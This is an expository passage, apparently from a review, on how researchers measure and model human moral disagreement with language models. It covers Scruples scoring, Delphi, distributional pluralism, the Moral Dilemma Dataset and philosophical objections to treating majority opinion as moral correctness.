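| 1 and 1 | Any split is equally likely | 50% | 29 points | 18% |
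| 0.1 and 0.1 | People mostly agree, but on which verdict is unclear | 50% | 46 points | 77% |

To train the model, the researchers score the whole set of votes on a story with a formula called the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood. It is easiest to follow one vote at a time. The probability that the next voter says "acceptable" is

(α for "acceptable" + "acceptable" votes so far) ÷ (total of the α's + all votes so far).

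All three forecasts give the first voter a 50% chance of saying "acceptable". If that voter says it, the chance that the second voter will too is 50.5% under the first forecast (51/101), 67% under the second (2/3) and 92% under the third (1.1/1.2). Multiplying the probabilities for successive votes gives the likelihood of the votes, apart from a factor for their order that is the same for every forecast. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of this likelihood, so ten matching votes produce a large penalty for the first forecast and a small one for the third.

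The three forecasts differ only from the second vote onwards, so one vote per story can be enough to teach a model what share of people approve, but not how sure to be about that share.

The Dirichlet output improved RoBERTa's cross-entropy on the test stories from 1.046 to 1.030. Most of that gain probably came from using all the votes instead of only the majority label, because an ordinary output trained on soft labels scored 1.027 on the development set, the same as the Dirichlet version. These scores depend only on the forecast shares, so they don't test whether the model was less certain when its forecasts were worse. Separating disagreement among people from the model's own uncertainty is useful in principle, since an assistant could tell a user either that people are split or that it can't predict their reaction, but the Scruples results don't establish that the method works.

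### Estimating the best possible score

Because commenters disagree, even a perfect forecast scores well above zero on many stories. Lourie and colleagues couldn't use human performance as a target either, since people find it hard to state a whole distribution of opinion. Instead, they estimated the score of a hypothetical forecaster who knows what share of the community would give each verdict on each story, but not which members will comment.

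The difficulty is that nobody knows those shares, and eight votes are a poor substitute. If all eight commenters on a story approve, a forecast of 100% gets a perfect score of zero, although the true share might be 90%. The estimate has to allow for this, and it does so in five steps:

1. Assume that each story has a true opinion distribution and that its votes are random draws from it.
2. Use one Dirichlet distribution to describe how the true distributions vary from story to story, and choose the α's that make the observed votes on all the stories most likely.
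3. For each story, add its vote counts to those α's. The result is a new Dirichlet distribution, which shows what the story's true shares could plausibly be.
4. Draw one plausible set of shares for each story, treat it as the all-knowing forecaster's report, and score it against the actual votes.
5. Repeat the draw between 2,000 and 10,000 times and average the scores.

Suppose there are two verdicts and the second step gives each an α of 1, so that every split is equally common. For the story with eight approvals, the α values become 9 and 1. The plausible shares of approval then average 90%, and the all-knowing forecaster's score averages 0.11 instead of zero.

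Lourie and colleagues tested the method on simulated votes, where they knew the right answer. The estimate of cross-entropy was off by 0.1% on data resembling the Scruples stories, 1.1% when each story had only three votes, and 0.4% when the true opinion distributions didn't follow a single Dirichlet distribution.

The method also assumes that commenters vote independently and that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdicts. The forum probably violates both assumptions, because commenters can read earlier replies before writing their own, and divisive stories may attract more commenters. If the first few comments sway later ones, the method still treats the resulting tally as the community's settled opinion and assumes that the all-knowing forecaster predicted it. A model that reads only the story can't predict the influence of early comments, so the estimated best score is probably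 somewhat better than any model could achieve.

### How close models have come

The table gives cross-entropy on the test sets. Lourie and colleagues report all the figures except those in the second row, which are calculated from how common each verdict is.

| Forecaster | Full stories | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| Same forecast every time, based on how common each verdict is | about 1.13 | about 0.69 |
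| BERT with Dirichlet output | 1.063 | 0.593 |
| RoBERTa with Dirichlet output | 1.030 | 0.566 |
| Estimated best | 0.742 | 0.498 |

On full stories, RoBERTa closed two thirds of the gap between a uniform guess and the best score. But a uniform guess is a very weak baseline, because it gives "more information needed" a 20% chance when only 2% of votes chose it. Across the development set, 54% of votes blamed the other party and 30% blamed the author. A forecaster who ignored the stories and repeated the overall vote frequencies would score about 1.13, and RoBERTa closed only about a quarter of the gap between that and the best score. (The 1.13 is approximate because the frequencies count every vote equally, while the test counts every story equally.) The paper lists its own baseline that ignores the stories at 1.609, the score of a uniform guess. It explains that calibration turned any model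 worse than a uniform guess into one, but a forecast based on the overall frequencies should have scored much better than that.

RoBERTa did much better on the pairs of actions, closing about two thirds of the gap between an uninformed forecast and the best score. Lourie and colleagues concluded that its main difficulty was following complicated stories, and that it had learned simpler moral judgments fairly well. The difference in performance supports their conclusion, but RoBERTa's input was also limited to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which cut off part of the longer stories.

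Later models have not clearly done better on this data, but researchers have mostly given them different tasks. In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI's leaderboard still listed only two entries, both from Lourie and colleagues. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on the pairs of actions. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a cross-entropy of 0.669. Three small open models scored between 0.71 and 0.74, worse than answering 50% every time, and further training on the human votes brought them only to between 0.68 and 0.70. All of these scores are far worse than the 0.566 RoBERTa achieved several years earlier.

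Overconfidence explains part of this. GPT-4o usually put about 90% on one of the two answers, whatever the pair. In one example, 80% of workers thought it worse to be angry at a distrustful boyfriend than to post amateur work on a piano forum. The GPT model put 99.8% on the same answer, and Senthilkumar and colleagues count this as a success. But its logarithmic score against the workers' votes is about 1.25, much worse than the 0.69 that a 50% forecast would get.

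The test was also a poor measure of forecasting ability. The models had to judge which action was less ethical, not estimate how people would vote. They also had to answer "yes" for the first action and "no" for the second, which is easy to mix up. Lourie and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models for the task and calibrated them before scoring. For the full stories, Senthilkumar and colleagues reduced the five possible answers to two, so those scores can't be compared with 1.030.

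In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) kept all five answers but scored the models against the majority label. They tried ten ways of prompting four models from 2025. With its best prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the label on 66% of stories, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each matched it on about 60%. Lourie and colleagues' baseline results imply that "other" is the majority label on about 67% of their test stories. If the newer sample had a similar mix, always answering "other" would have matched or beaten all four models. These scores don't show that the models understood nothing, because always answering "other" would never identify an author who was at fault. Neither study can show how well a recent model would do on the original Scruples task, but researchers have used other data to test whether current models can forecast disagreement.

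### Whose opinion the forecast describes

One objection to scoring models against opinion is that it's unclear whose opinion counts. A forecaster can answer by naming a population, replacing "70% of people approve", which is too vague to test, with "70% of commenters on this forum between November 2018 and April 2019 approve". Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a model trained on people's judgments can at best imitate the population that supplied them, at the time they were collected. They mean this as a criticism, but someone who wants only an opinion forecast can accept it as a description of what the forecast covers.

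Naming the population makes the forecast testable, but no scoring rule determines which population to name. Suppose 70% of the forum's commenters approve of the millionaire's silence, while only 30% of married people over 60 do. A model could forecast both figures perfectly. If a 65-year-old user asks a chatbot how people would see the matter, the chatbot's developer still has to decide which figure the user gets.

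Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may not suit another, and urge developers to consider the norms of their own users' communities. This advice is reasonable for questions of etiquette but works less well when an act affects people outside the community. Talat and colleagues note that in some parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views about Roma. A forecast of local opinion about a landlord who turns away a Roma family could be perfectly accurate yet give the family's own view almost no weight. Polling Roma, the whole country or people in general would give different numbers, and choosing whom to poll is partly a moral decision.

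In practice, researchers often choose whose opinions to use based on convenience. They use the forum because its verdicts are public and plentiful, and crowd workers because they are easy to hire. Screening can also select people in a less visible way. Before workers could judge the Scruples pairs, they had to pass a check by software that rates people's reliability by how much they agree with one another. This helps catch careless workers, but it may also exclude people with unusual moral views, so the votes could understate how much crowd workers disagree.

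A model may misdescribe opinion in a place even when the question names that place. Delphi's training judgments came mainly from educated, white Americans. It correctly labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. A developer who wants forecasts for a new population therefore has to test them against verdicts from that population.

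### When a description becomes advice

Others, including LaCroix and Luccioni, object that opinion is not ethics. Researchers who forecast opinion can reply that they claim only to describe what people think. Jiang and colleagues say they release their collection of judgments without necessarily endorsing them. The reply is a good one as long as people use the system only as a description of opinion, but the history of Delphi suggests they often won't.

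The Allen Institute for AI put a public version of Delphi online in October 2021. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the institute first billed it as a "moral machine". Visitors soon got it to produce racist and sexist judgments. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards required users to accept terms before asking a question. Talat and colleagues quote the disclaimer's warning that the outputs "should not be used for advice for humans". They also note that the 2021 version of Delphi was trained partly on the Scruples pairs, so votes that one team collected to describe opinion were used to build a system that gave the public moral judgments.

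Talat and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond careless publicity. A moral judgment states how things ought to be, they argue, so a system that produces such judgments creates and reinforces norms whatever its makers intend. This argument is persuasive about Delphi, which answers "it's wrong" without attributing that view to anyone. It is weaker against a system that answers "about 70% of this forum's commenters would call this acceptable", because a user can believe that and still reject the majority's view. Talat and colleagues also allow that a model of people's judgments might help describe a population's views, provided that researchers check it against surveys and other established methods.

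Even a carefully worded forecast can determine what a system does. Jiang and colleagues report that developers have used Delphi to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games and to make chatbots safer. In their own experiment, they used Delphi to choose among candidate sentences for a story, favouring the most morally positive, and human raters found the resulting stories more caring and fair. These may be good uses, but they aren't purely descriptive. A developer who blocks every action that most people would condemn has added a rule about how to act on opinion. That rule needs its own moral defence, because the accuracy of the forecasts doesn't support it.

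Tests of a system can also go beyond describing opinion. Jiang and colleagues checked Delphi for bias with about 8,000 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, such as the statement that poor people have the right to own property. They counted an error whenever Delphi disagreed. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, and additional training data, collected partly to correct such mistakes, reduced this to 0.7%. There are good moral reasons to want that correction. But the method is a valid test of opinion forecasts only if the people whose judgments Delphi predicts would affirm every right for every group. If some of them share Delphi's bias, correcting the model makes it fairer but its forecasts less accurate, so the developer has to decide whether fairness or accuracy matters more.

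The name of a score can obscure the same distinction. Thomas and colleagues average a model's agreement with the Scruples labels and its results on two other tests into a "Moral Competence Score". They state that the tests measure agreement with a dataset's labels and the stability of a model's answers, but a reader who sees only the name could easily take a high score to mean that the model's judgments are right.

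Finally, a forecast can change its readers' opinions, as the forum's verdicts did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. A chatbot that reported such forecasts to millions of users might make some of them less overconfident and persuade others to abandon a correct minority view. We couldn't tell which effect was larger from the accuracy of its forecasts.

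## The view that a model's own answers should vary as people's do

Some researchers want a model's own moral judgments, and not only its predictions of what people think, to match the spread of human opinion. On this view, if 70 of 100 people call the millionaire's silence acceptable, the model should call it acceptable in about 70% of its conversations on the subject.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this property distributional pluralism. A model has it if it is as likely to give each response to a question as a randomly chosen member of a specified population is. The paper also describes two alternatives. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that a public considers acceptable at a given time.) A steerably pluralistic model takes on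 whichever perspective someone specifies, such as a religious tradition or a school of philosophy.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating populations, such as to test a survey before paying real people to answer it. They list giving advice under Overton pluralism instead. Others have since applied the distributional standard to moral advice, where it is much more disputed.

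### One adviser for millions of people

The best case for applying this view to advice is about scale. Suppose 55% of people think an act is acceptable and 45% think it isn't, and a million people face the decision. If each of them asks one randomly chosen person, about 550,000 will hear that the act is acceptable and 450,000 will hear that it isn't. If they all ask the same chatbot, and it always sides with the majority, all one million will hear that the act is acceptable. A new version of the chatbot that leaned slightly the other way would then reverse the advice for everyone, even if public opinion hadn't changed.

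Sorensen and colleagues make a related point about "algorithmic monocultures", which they say increase unfairness when many decision makers use the same algorithm. A model that always gives the majority's answer to the 55/45 dilemma would give a million people the same bad advice if the majority is wrong, and few of them would meet anyone who was told otherwise.

Models seem to be this uniform when the question stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* put 2,939 forum dilemmas to each model three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of them, and DeepSeek V3, the least consistent of the four models, did so on 86.6%. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) asked 22 models about deliberately ambiguous dilemmas, 60 times each. Newer models from most developers typically chose to break a moral rule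 in under a quarter of their answers. Scherrer and colleagues, who wrote the original dilemmas, had found that earlier models did so much closer to 50% of the time.

Real users see more variety than this, because they describe their problems in different ways. In the *Fragility* study, retelling a dilemma from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. But this variety comes from wording, and there is no reason to expect it to match the spread of human opinion.

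Training may explain some of the uniformity. A language model first learns to predict human text, and its developers score the predictions with the logarithmic score. That score is proper, so in principle the model learns how often people give each answer. Developers then train it further towards responses that people rate highly, and this stage doesn't reward matching a distribution. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after the second stage on questions from international opinion surveys, using a measure of distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance from American opinion rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B. Distance also rose in nearly every other comparison. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the two versions were the same model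 before and after the second stage.

These models are old, but *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a similar problem in newer work on the same kind of survey question and calls it "majority-default collapse". In 56.8% of its question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will often be badly wrong about the population.

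### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* is the fullest test of this view on moral questions. Giuseppe Russo and three colleagues posted it in July 2025 and published an expanded version in March 2026. They collected 22,451 posts from r/AmItheAsshole from the second half of 2024 and kept only the replies that blamed the poster (YTA) or the other party (NTA). Their Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. According to the 2025 version, 63% of verdicts were NTA and 27% were YTA. The published version swaps the two labels, probably by mistake, since the forum usually sides with the poster.

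Russo and colleagues discarded most of the collected posts because they wanted to rule out memorisation. Language models learn from huge amounts of Reddit text, so a model might remember a thread's outcome instead of judging the story. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's style and vocabulary. They then asked the same model three times whether the retelling looked like a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of stories that it never flagged.

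The retelling also reduced flattery. On the original posts, models matched the commenters well when more than 90% of them supported the poster (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12), but much less well when more than 90% condemned the poster (over 0.35). After the retelling, the divergences were 0.12 and 0.14.

A weakness of this procedure is that people and models judged different texts. Russo and colleagues checked that the retellings kept the original meaning by giving 100 people either the originals or the retellings and asking factual questions, such as who the narrator was and what the dispute was about. On each question, 86% to 92% of those who read the retellings gave the most common answer among those who read the originals. But the researchers did not ask participants for a verdict. The retellings printed in the paper are all in the third person, and in the *Fragility* study, switching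 to the third person changed 27.3% of models' verdicts. If people's verdicts also depend on how a story is told, some of the measured gap comes from the rewriting.

Each model then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, and the researchers measured the gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts. They tested ten models, all now several generations old, both with randomness turned off and with it at a normal setting.

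| System | Average gap, randomness off | Average gap, normal randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Council of all the models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The council took its answers from different models in turn, and its small advantage suggests that disagreement among models partly resembles disagreement among people. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender didn't help, and gave a gap of 0.29 with normal randomness.

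The paper takes its title from a result about consensus, the share of commenters on the larger side. Models' judgments were close to people's when consensus was above 90%. Near an even split, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when people largely agree, and that alignment "deteriorates sharply" as disagreement grows.

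### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Some of that deterioration would happen even if the model identified the majority view correctly every time. If a model always gives the majority verdict, its gap is one minus the majority's share, so the gap grows from 0.05 when 95% of people agree to 0.45 when 55% do.

Chance also adds to the gap. Suppose people are evenly split, and a perfect model has a 50% chance of giving each verdict. With 32 human votes and 32 model answers, the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 32), or 0.125, and its average size is about 0.10. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, against treating human percentages as exact.

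The dataset has almost the same number of dilemmas in each of five bands of consensus, so the scores of hypothetical models are easy to calculate. The figures below use the midpoint of each band, and only the last column includes chance.

| Share of people on the larger side | Always gives the majority verdict | Gives each verdict half the time | Perfect match, with 32 votes and 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
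| 55% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 65% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The gap that Russo and colleagues found is real, because 0.30 to 0.34 on the most divided dilemmas is about three times what chance would produce. It is also smaller than the 0.45 gap a model would have if it always sided with the majority, so the models must have varied their answers on at least some of these dilemmas. But GPT-4o-mini's average gap of 0.25 is no better than the result of tossing a coin for every answer without reading the story.

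An average gap also combines two faults, varying too little and taking the minority's side. The results with randomness off help separate them. A model that gives one fixed answer per dilemma would average 0.25 if it always chose the majority's side. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.34, which implies it took the minority's side on about 18% of dilemmas, assuming such errors were equally common at every level of consensus. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure is about 32%. The true rates are likely higher, because the models did well where people agreed, so most of the errors probably fell on divided dilemmas, where each one adds less to the gap. Making the answers more random would make these errors harder to detect but wouldn't correct them.

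The direction of the trend depends on what a model does by default. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, found the opposite trend on r/relationship_advice, a forum whose members often tell people to leave their partners. Four models gave free-form advice on 11,565 posts, and van Nuenen compared how often their advice and the top human comments used the language of leaving. The difference was 0.17 on posts where at least half the comments used such language, and 0.34 where at least 80% did. These models tended to hedge, so they were furthest from people when people were most certain, much like the coin-tossing model in the table. Neither trend shows by itself that a model understands some dilemmas better than others.

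### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. Software extracted the moral values mentioned in each explanation, and then software and human reviewers sorted 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2%. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Part of the difference may come from the format, since the models were given a fixed prompt requesting a concise explanation, while commenters wrote whatever they liked.

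The researchers' remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, makes the model judge each dilemma from many different sets of values:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human explanations.
2. Adjust these frequencies for each topic, using a Dirichlet distribution centred on the overall frequencies. A setting called α controls how far a topic can depart from them.
3. For every human judgment of a dilemma, draw a random profile of values from its topic's frequencies, with a weight for each value.
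4. Ask the model to judge the dilemma as someone with that profile, and combine the verdicts.

For the millionaire's dilemma, one draw might give heavy weight to privacy and self-reliance, and another to honesty and marital respect. The profiles contain no information about how people voted on the dilemma itself.

The average gap fell from 0.22 for the council to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. Profiles built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, a theory in psychology, brought no improvement. This suggests that varying the prompt isn't enough and that the more specific values matter.

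The results are almost too good, however. The average gap of 0.08 matches the table's figure for a perfect model. On the most divided dilemmas the gap was 0.05, but a model whose chance of answering "acceptable" exactly equalled the observed human share would still miss that share by about 0.07 with 32 answers. Pooling the answers from several runs could explain this, but the paper describes one answer for each human judgment. The result also depends heavily on α. The average gap was 0.08 with α at 10, but 0.14 at 5 and 0.12 at 20, and the researchers compared these settings on the same dilemmas. Their test on 300 new dilemmas is a better guide, and it still shows a large improvement, with the gap falling from 0.24 to 0.11.

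### The cost of answering by random draw

Even a model that matched the human split might be a poor adviser, because each user normally gets one answer. Suppose 70% of people accept the millionaire's silence. A model that samples its verdict in the same proportions agrees with a randomly chosen person 58% of the time, while a model that always gives the majority verdict agrees 70% of the time.

If a share p of people hold the majority view, sampling lowers the rate of agreement by (1 − p)(2p − 1). The loss is greatest at a 75/25 split, where it is 12.5 percentage points. It is only 4.5 points at 55/45, the kind of close case that motivates sampling.

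The loss is just as small at 95/5, but the minority's answers can do more harm there. If 95% of people condemn an act, one user in 20 will get the answer that it is fine from a perfectly matched model. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributional model will produce harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and suggest first limiting it to reasonable answers. Users can also ask again until they get the answer they want. If 70% of people condemn an act, someone who wants permission for it has a 66% chance of getting it within three tries.

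Drawing a verdict at random doesn't tailor the answer to the user, either. Two friends may give different advice because they know different things about the person asking, whereas sampled verdicts differ only by chance. Wu and Bodhwani also show that a model can match overall opinion perfectly and still make large errors about groups. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large, accept an act. A model that swaps the two figures would be off by 60 percentage points for each group but would still match the overall 50/50 split.

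A defender of sampling could reply that varied answers are meant to protect a society from making the same mistake everywhere, not to agree with a random person. In the earlier example of a million users and a 70/30 split, if the majority is right, a model that always sides with it misleads nobody, while sampling misleads 300,000 people. If the majority is wrong, the first model misleads all million and sampling misleads 700,000. Sampling therefore limits the worst outcome, but it misleads more people on average whenever the majority is more likely to be right than wrong. That trade is worthwhile only if a universal mistake is much worse than the same number of scattered ones, perhaps because scattered mistakes leave some people able to notice and object.

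### Describing the disagreement in one answer

A model can tell every user how people disagree, which avoids both giving everyone the same verdict and picking one at random. It might say that about 70% of the forum's commenters would accept the millionaire's silence, mostly because they see money as a private matter, while the rest think partners owe each other openness.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Russo and colleagues concede that their test assumes repeated questions, although users often see a single reply, and they propose an answer of this kind. They tested the idea in the published version by merging several value profiles into a single explanation. One hundred people compared merged explanations with ordinary ones on five dilemmas each. Participants rated the merged explanations as better at reflecting several perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale), but preferred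 them overall only 51.6% of the time. The paper reports this preference as statistically significant (p = 0.032), which is hard to reconcile with 500 comparisons, since a split at least as uneven as 258 to 242 would arise by chance about half the time.

Ordinary training may already push models toward covering a range of answers in one reply. Lake and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that models trained to be helpful look less diverse in their answers largely because one longer answer now covers what several used to. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to cover that range deliberately. If Lake and colleagues are right, a test that reduces each reply to one verdict will not capture some of the variety that users see.

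Sorensen and colleagues warn that describing a disagreement can create false balance, in which a fringe opinion appears beside a near-consensus as if the two had equal support. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, which requires the model to forecast opinion accurately. Wu and Bodhwani caution that sampled answers and stated percentages are different measurements, so developers can't assume that a model's sampled answers will provide an accurate forecast.

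Describing the spread of opinion also lets the model name the population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether a distributional model should reflect global users, local communities, experts or marginalised groups, and argues that its output can seem neutral while hiding how the mix of opinions came about. A user who reads only "acceptable" can't tell that the answer was sampled, or whose opinions set the odds.

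Some users will still ask which side the model takes. If it answers, its developer again has to choose between giving everyone the same verdict and letting verdicts vary as people's do. The model could also decline to take a side, as models often do when they aren't required to give a verdict. In the *Fragility* study, 21% of replies to the original dilemmas contained no verdict once the researchers removed the instruction to choose one.

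## The view that agreement with people is not moral correctness

A model could perfectly forecast opinion, or copy its spread, and still be wrong about the millionaire. Seventy readers in 100 accept the silence, but they may have overlooked something that the other 30 noticed. Some critics therefore reject agreement with people as a measure of how ethical a system is. They mostly accept that researchers can measure opinion, but object to what researchers conclude from it.

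### From survey answers to an "ethical" score

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, builds the objection on the definition of a benchmark. The argument has four steps:

1. A benchmark is a dataset plus a metric, which is a way of scoring a model's answers against the data.
2. If the data are people's answers to a survey, the metric measures how close the model's answers come to theirs.
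3. What people answered is a sociological fact, meaning a fact about those people.
4. Anyone who calls the top-scoring model the most ethical one is therefore treating a fact about opinion as a fact about right and wrong.

The argument holds whether or not the people surveyed are mistaken. If they are right, a model that agrees with them is right too, but the score can't show this.

Other benchmarks also rely on human labels, but those labels can be checked against the items they describe. People decided which photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, show a bird, and anyone who doubts a label can look at the photograph again. LaCroix and Luccioni cite research that used such checks to find errors in an average of 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets. A moral label on the millionaire's story cannot be checked this way, because rereading the story only produces another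 opinion.

LaCroix also argues that testing machines on moral dilemmas is a "category mistake", because dilemmas have no right answer by design. LaCroix's example is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push a person onto the track to stop it, although both acts kill one person to save five. Philosophers use such pairs of cases to find out which difference matters to people. Foot's subject was abortion, and trolleys were useful because few people have fixed opinions about them. According to LaCroix, a dilemma supports only the conditional conclusion that if people have certain intuitions, then a certain principle explains them.

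This second argument is narrower and easier to dispute. A utilitarian thinks the trolley problem has a right answer, and LaCroix accepts that dilemmas could serve as tests if philosophers had established that utilitarianism is correct. Many of the forum's stories aren't dilemmas in Foot's sense, and some may have a plain answer. The four-step argument also applies to those cases, because it concerns what the score measures, whether the case is hard or easy.

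Researchers can slip from claiming that a model agrees with people to claiming that it is morally correct, even when they know the difference. Lourie and colleagues meant Scruples only for predicting a community's norms, yet LaCroix quotes a 2020 version of their paper as saying that the dataset helps models "learn basic ethical understanding". LaCroix worries that such language will spread to industry, where a company could call its car ethical because it did well on a set of trolley problems.

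LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers talk about values instead of ethics. The word "ethical" suggests a single standard for everyone, but values belong to someone, so talking about them leads people to ask whose they are. Instead of "this car behaves ethically", researchers would say "this car's choices match the preferences of most visitors to this website". The change could also expose commercial motives. Buyers may prefer a car that always protects its passengers, and a company could present that priority as ethical when it is mainly good for sales.

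The new wording makes the claim more accurate, but it doesn't answer the moral question. After a researcher has said which values people hold and who holds them, someone still has to decide whether a car should act on those values.

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that an ethics benchmark is impossible because it would need a moral ground truth, whose existence philosophers dispute, and because no dataset can cover all the rare situations that a system will meet. The second reason would also count against driving tests, which leave out rare situations but still identify some people who shouldn't drive. Nearly every moral theory condemns a system that approves of genocide because it creates jobs, so a benchmark of such cases could likewise catch some bad systems, although passing it wouldn't show that a system was good.

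### The Moral Machine and the proposal to vote

LaCroix's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars. Players saw crashes that a car could not avoid and chose between two outcomes, such as killing the passengers or killing pedestrians. The characters differed in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and some pedestrians were crossing illegally. Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, with nearly 40 million data points. Players around the world tended to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

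These results describe what players prefer. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed using the same data to make decisions. (LaCroix dates the proposal to a month after the survey results, but that fits only a revised version.) Their system has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used about 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million players.
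2. Software learns a model of each player's preferences, based on features such as the number and age of the victims. The model can then predict the player's choice in crashes that the player never saw.
3. The software combines the individual models into one model of the whole group.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, it predicts how the group would rank the available outcomes and applies a voting rule to pick one.

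In the version that the researchers built, each outcome has a typical utility, μ, and voters' own utilities vary around it in a bell curve. The predicted share of voters who prefer outcome a to outcome b is

Φ(μₐ − μᵦ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If the two typical utilities are equal, the vote splits evenly, and a difference of 0.84 gives an 80/20 split. The researchers prove that the outcome with the highest μ wins, or ties for first place, under any voting rule that meets three conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike, treat all outcomes alike and never penalise an outcome for gaining support. Most familiar rules qualify, so the designers don't have to choose among them. The result also means that the car acts in the same way on an 80/20 vote as on a 51/49 vote, so it ignores the size of the majority just as a majority label does.

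LaCroix and Luccioni object that treating agreement with people as moral correctness derives an "ought" from an "is", an error that David Hume is usually credited with identifying. Most players of the Moral Machine said they would spare the younger person, but it doesn't follow that a car should.

A good defence of the proposal is that the car has to do something, and if the public doesn't decide what, the manufacturer will, with a commercial reason to favour the passengers. Pedestrians bear some of the risk without having bought the car, so they have a claim to be consulted. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that ethicists have debated the underlying principles for centuries without agreeing on them. Democracies settle many such questions by voting, without proof that the majority is right. This defence gets from "is" to "ought" by adding a moral premise, that the public should decide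 matters that affect everyone when there is no agreed answer. A critic can reject that premise, but someone who states it openly isn't committing a fallacy.

Noothigattu and colleagues also limit the vote to cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do.

This defence supports the legitimacy of the decision. A voter who loses a referendum can accept the result and still believe that the majority was wrong. Similarly, a manufacturer could defend a car's choice by saying that the public had made it, but this wouldn't show that the choice was morally correct. A benchmark that counts the majority's choice as the right answer depends on the further claim that this choice is morally correct.

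The Moral Machine was also a bad substitute for an election. Its players chose to take part, and people without internet access couldn't. Nobody had to debate the options or live with the result. Some of the questions probably shouldn't go to a vote at all, such as whether to save people of higher or lower social status. If most players had wanted to sacrifice the poor, that would have been a reason to protect the poor from the vote, as constitutional rights do in many democracies.

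### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi, the model that Jiang and colleagues trained to judge everyday acts, drew similar criticism soon after its release. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, an early version of the critique discussed above, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue that Delphi's method implicitly treats the average view as correct.

Talat and colleagues contrast this with a famous contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, which anyone could check on a scale. They argue that moral questions, unlike the question of the ox's weight, have no single answer that people can verify, and that treating the two kinds of question alike is a category error.

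The weaker claim in this comparison is that an average of moral judgments isn't automatically correct, which is hard to deny. The stronger claim is that a crowd can't be right or wrong about moral questions in the way it can about an ox's weight. Many moral realists would reject the stronger claim. Whether a majority view can be evidence of what is right is a separate question.

Talat and colleagues also find a contradiction in the use of diverse training data, which Jiang and colleagues had presented as a strength. Diverse judgments are useful in a survey because they show how people disagree, but a system that turns conflicting judgments into a single moral code has to contradict itself or discard some of them. This is a serious problem for a model like Delphi that gives one verdict, but not for an opinion forecast, which can report how opinion is divided.

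Talat and colleagues' deepest objection is that societies revise their ethics through argument and dissent, and a model trained on existing judgments allows for neither. They call such a model "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a way to take part or object. No particular person has to answer for Delphi's verdicts either. A crowd worker can defend or withdraw a judgment, but Delphi combines many workers' judgments into a new one.

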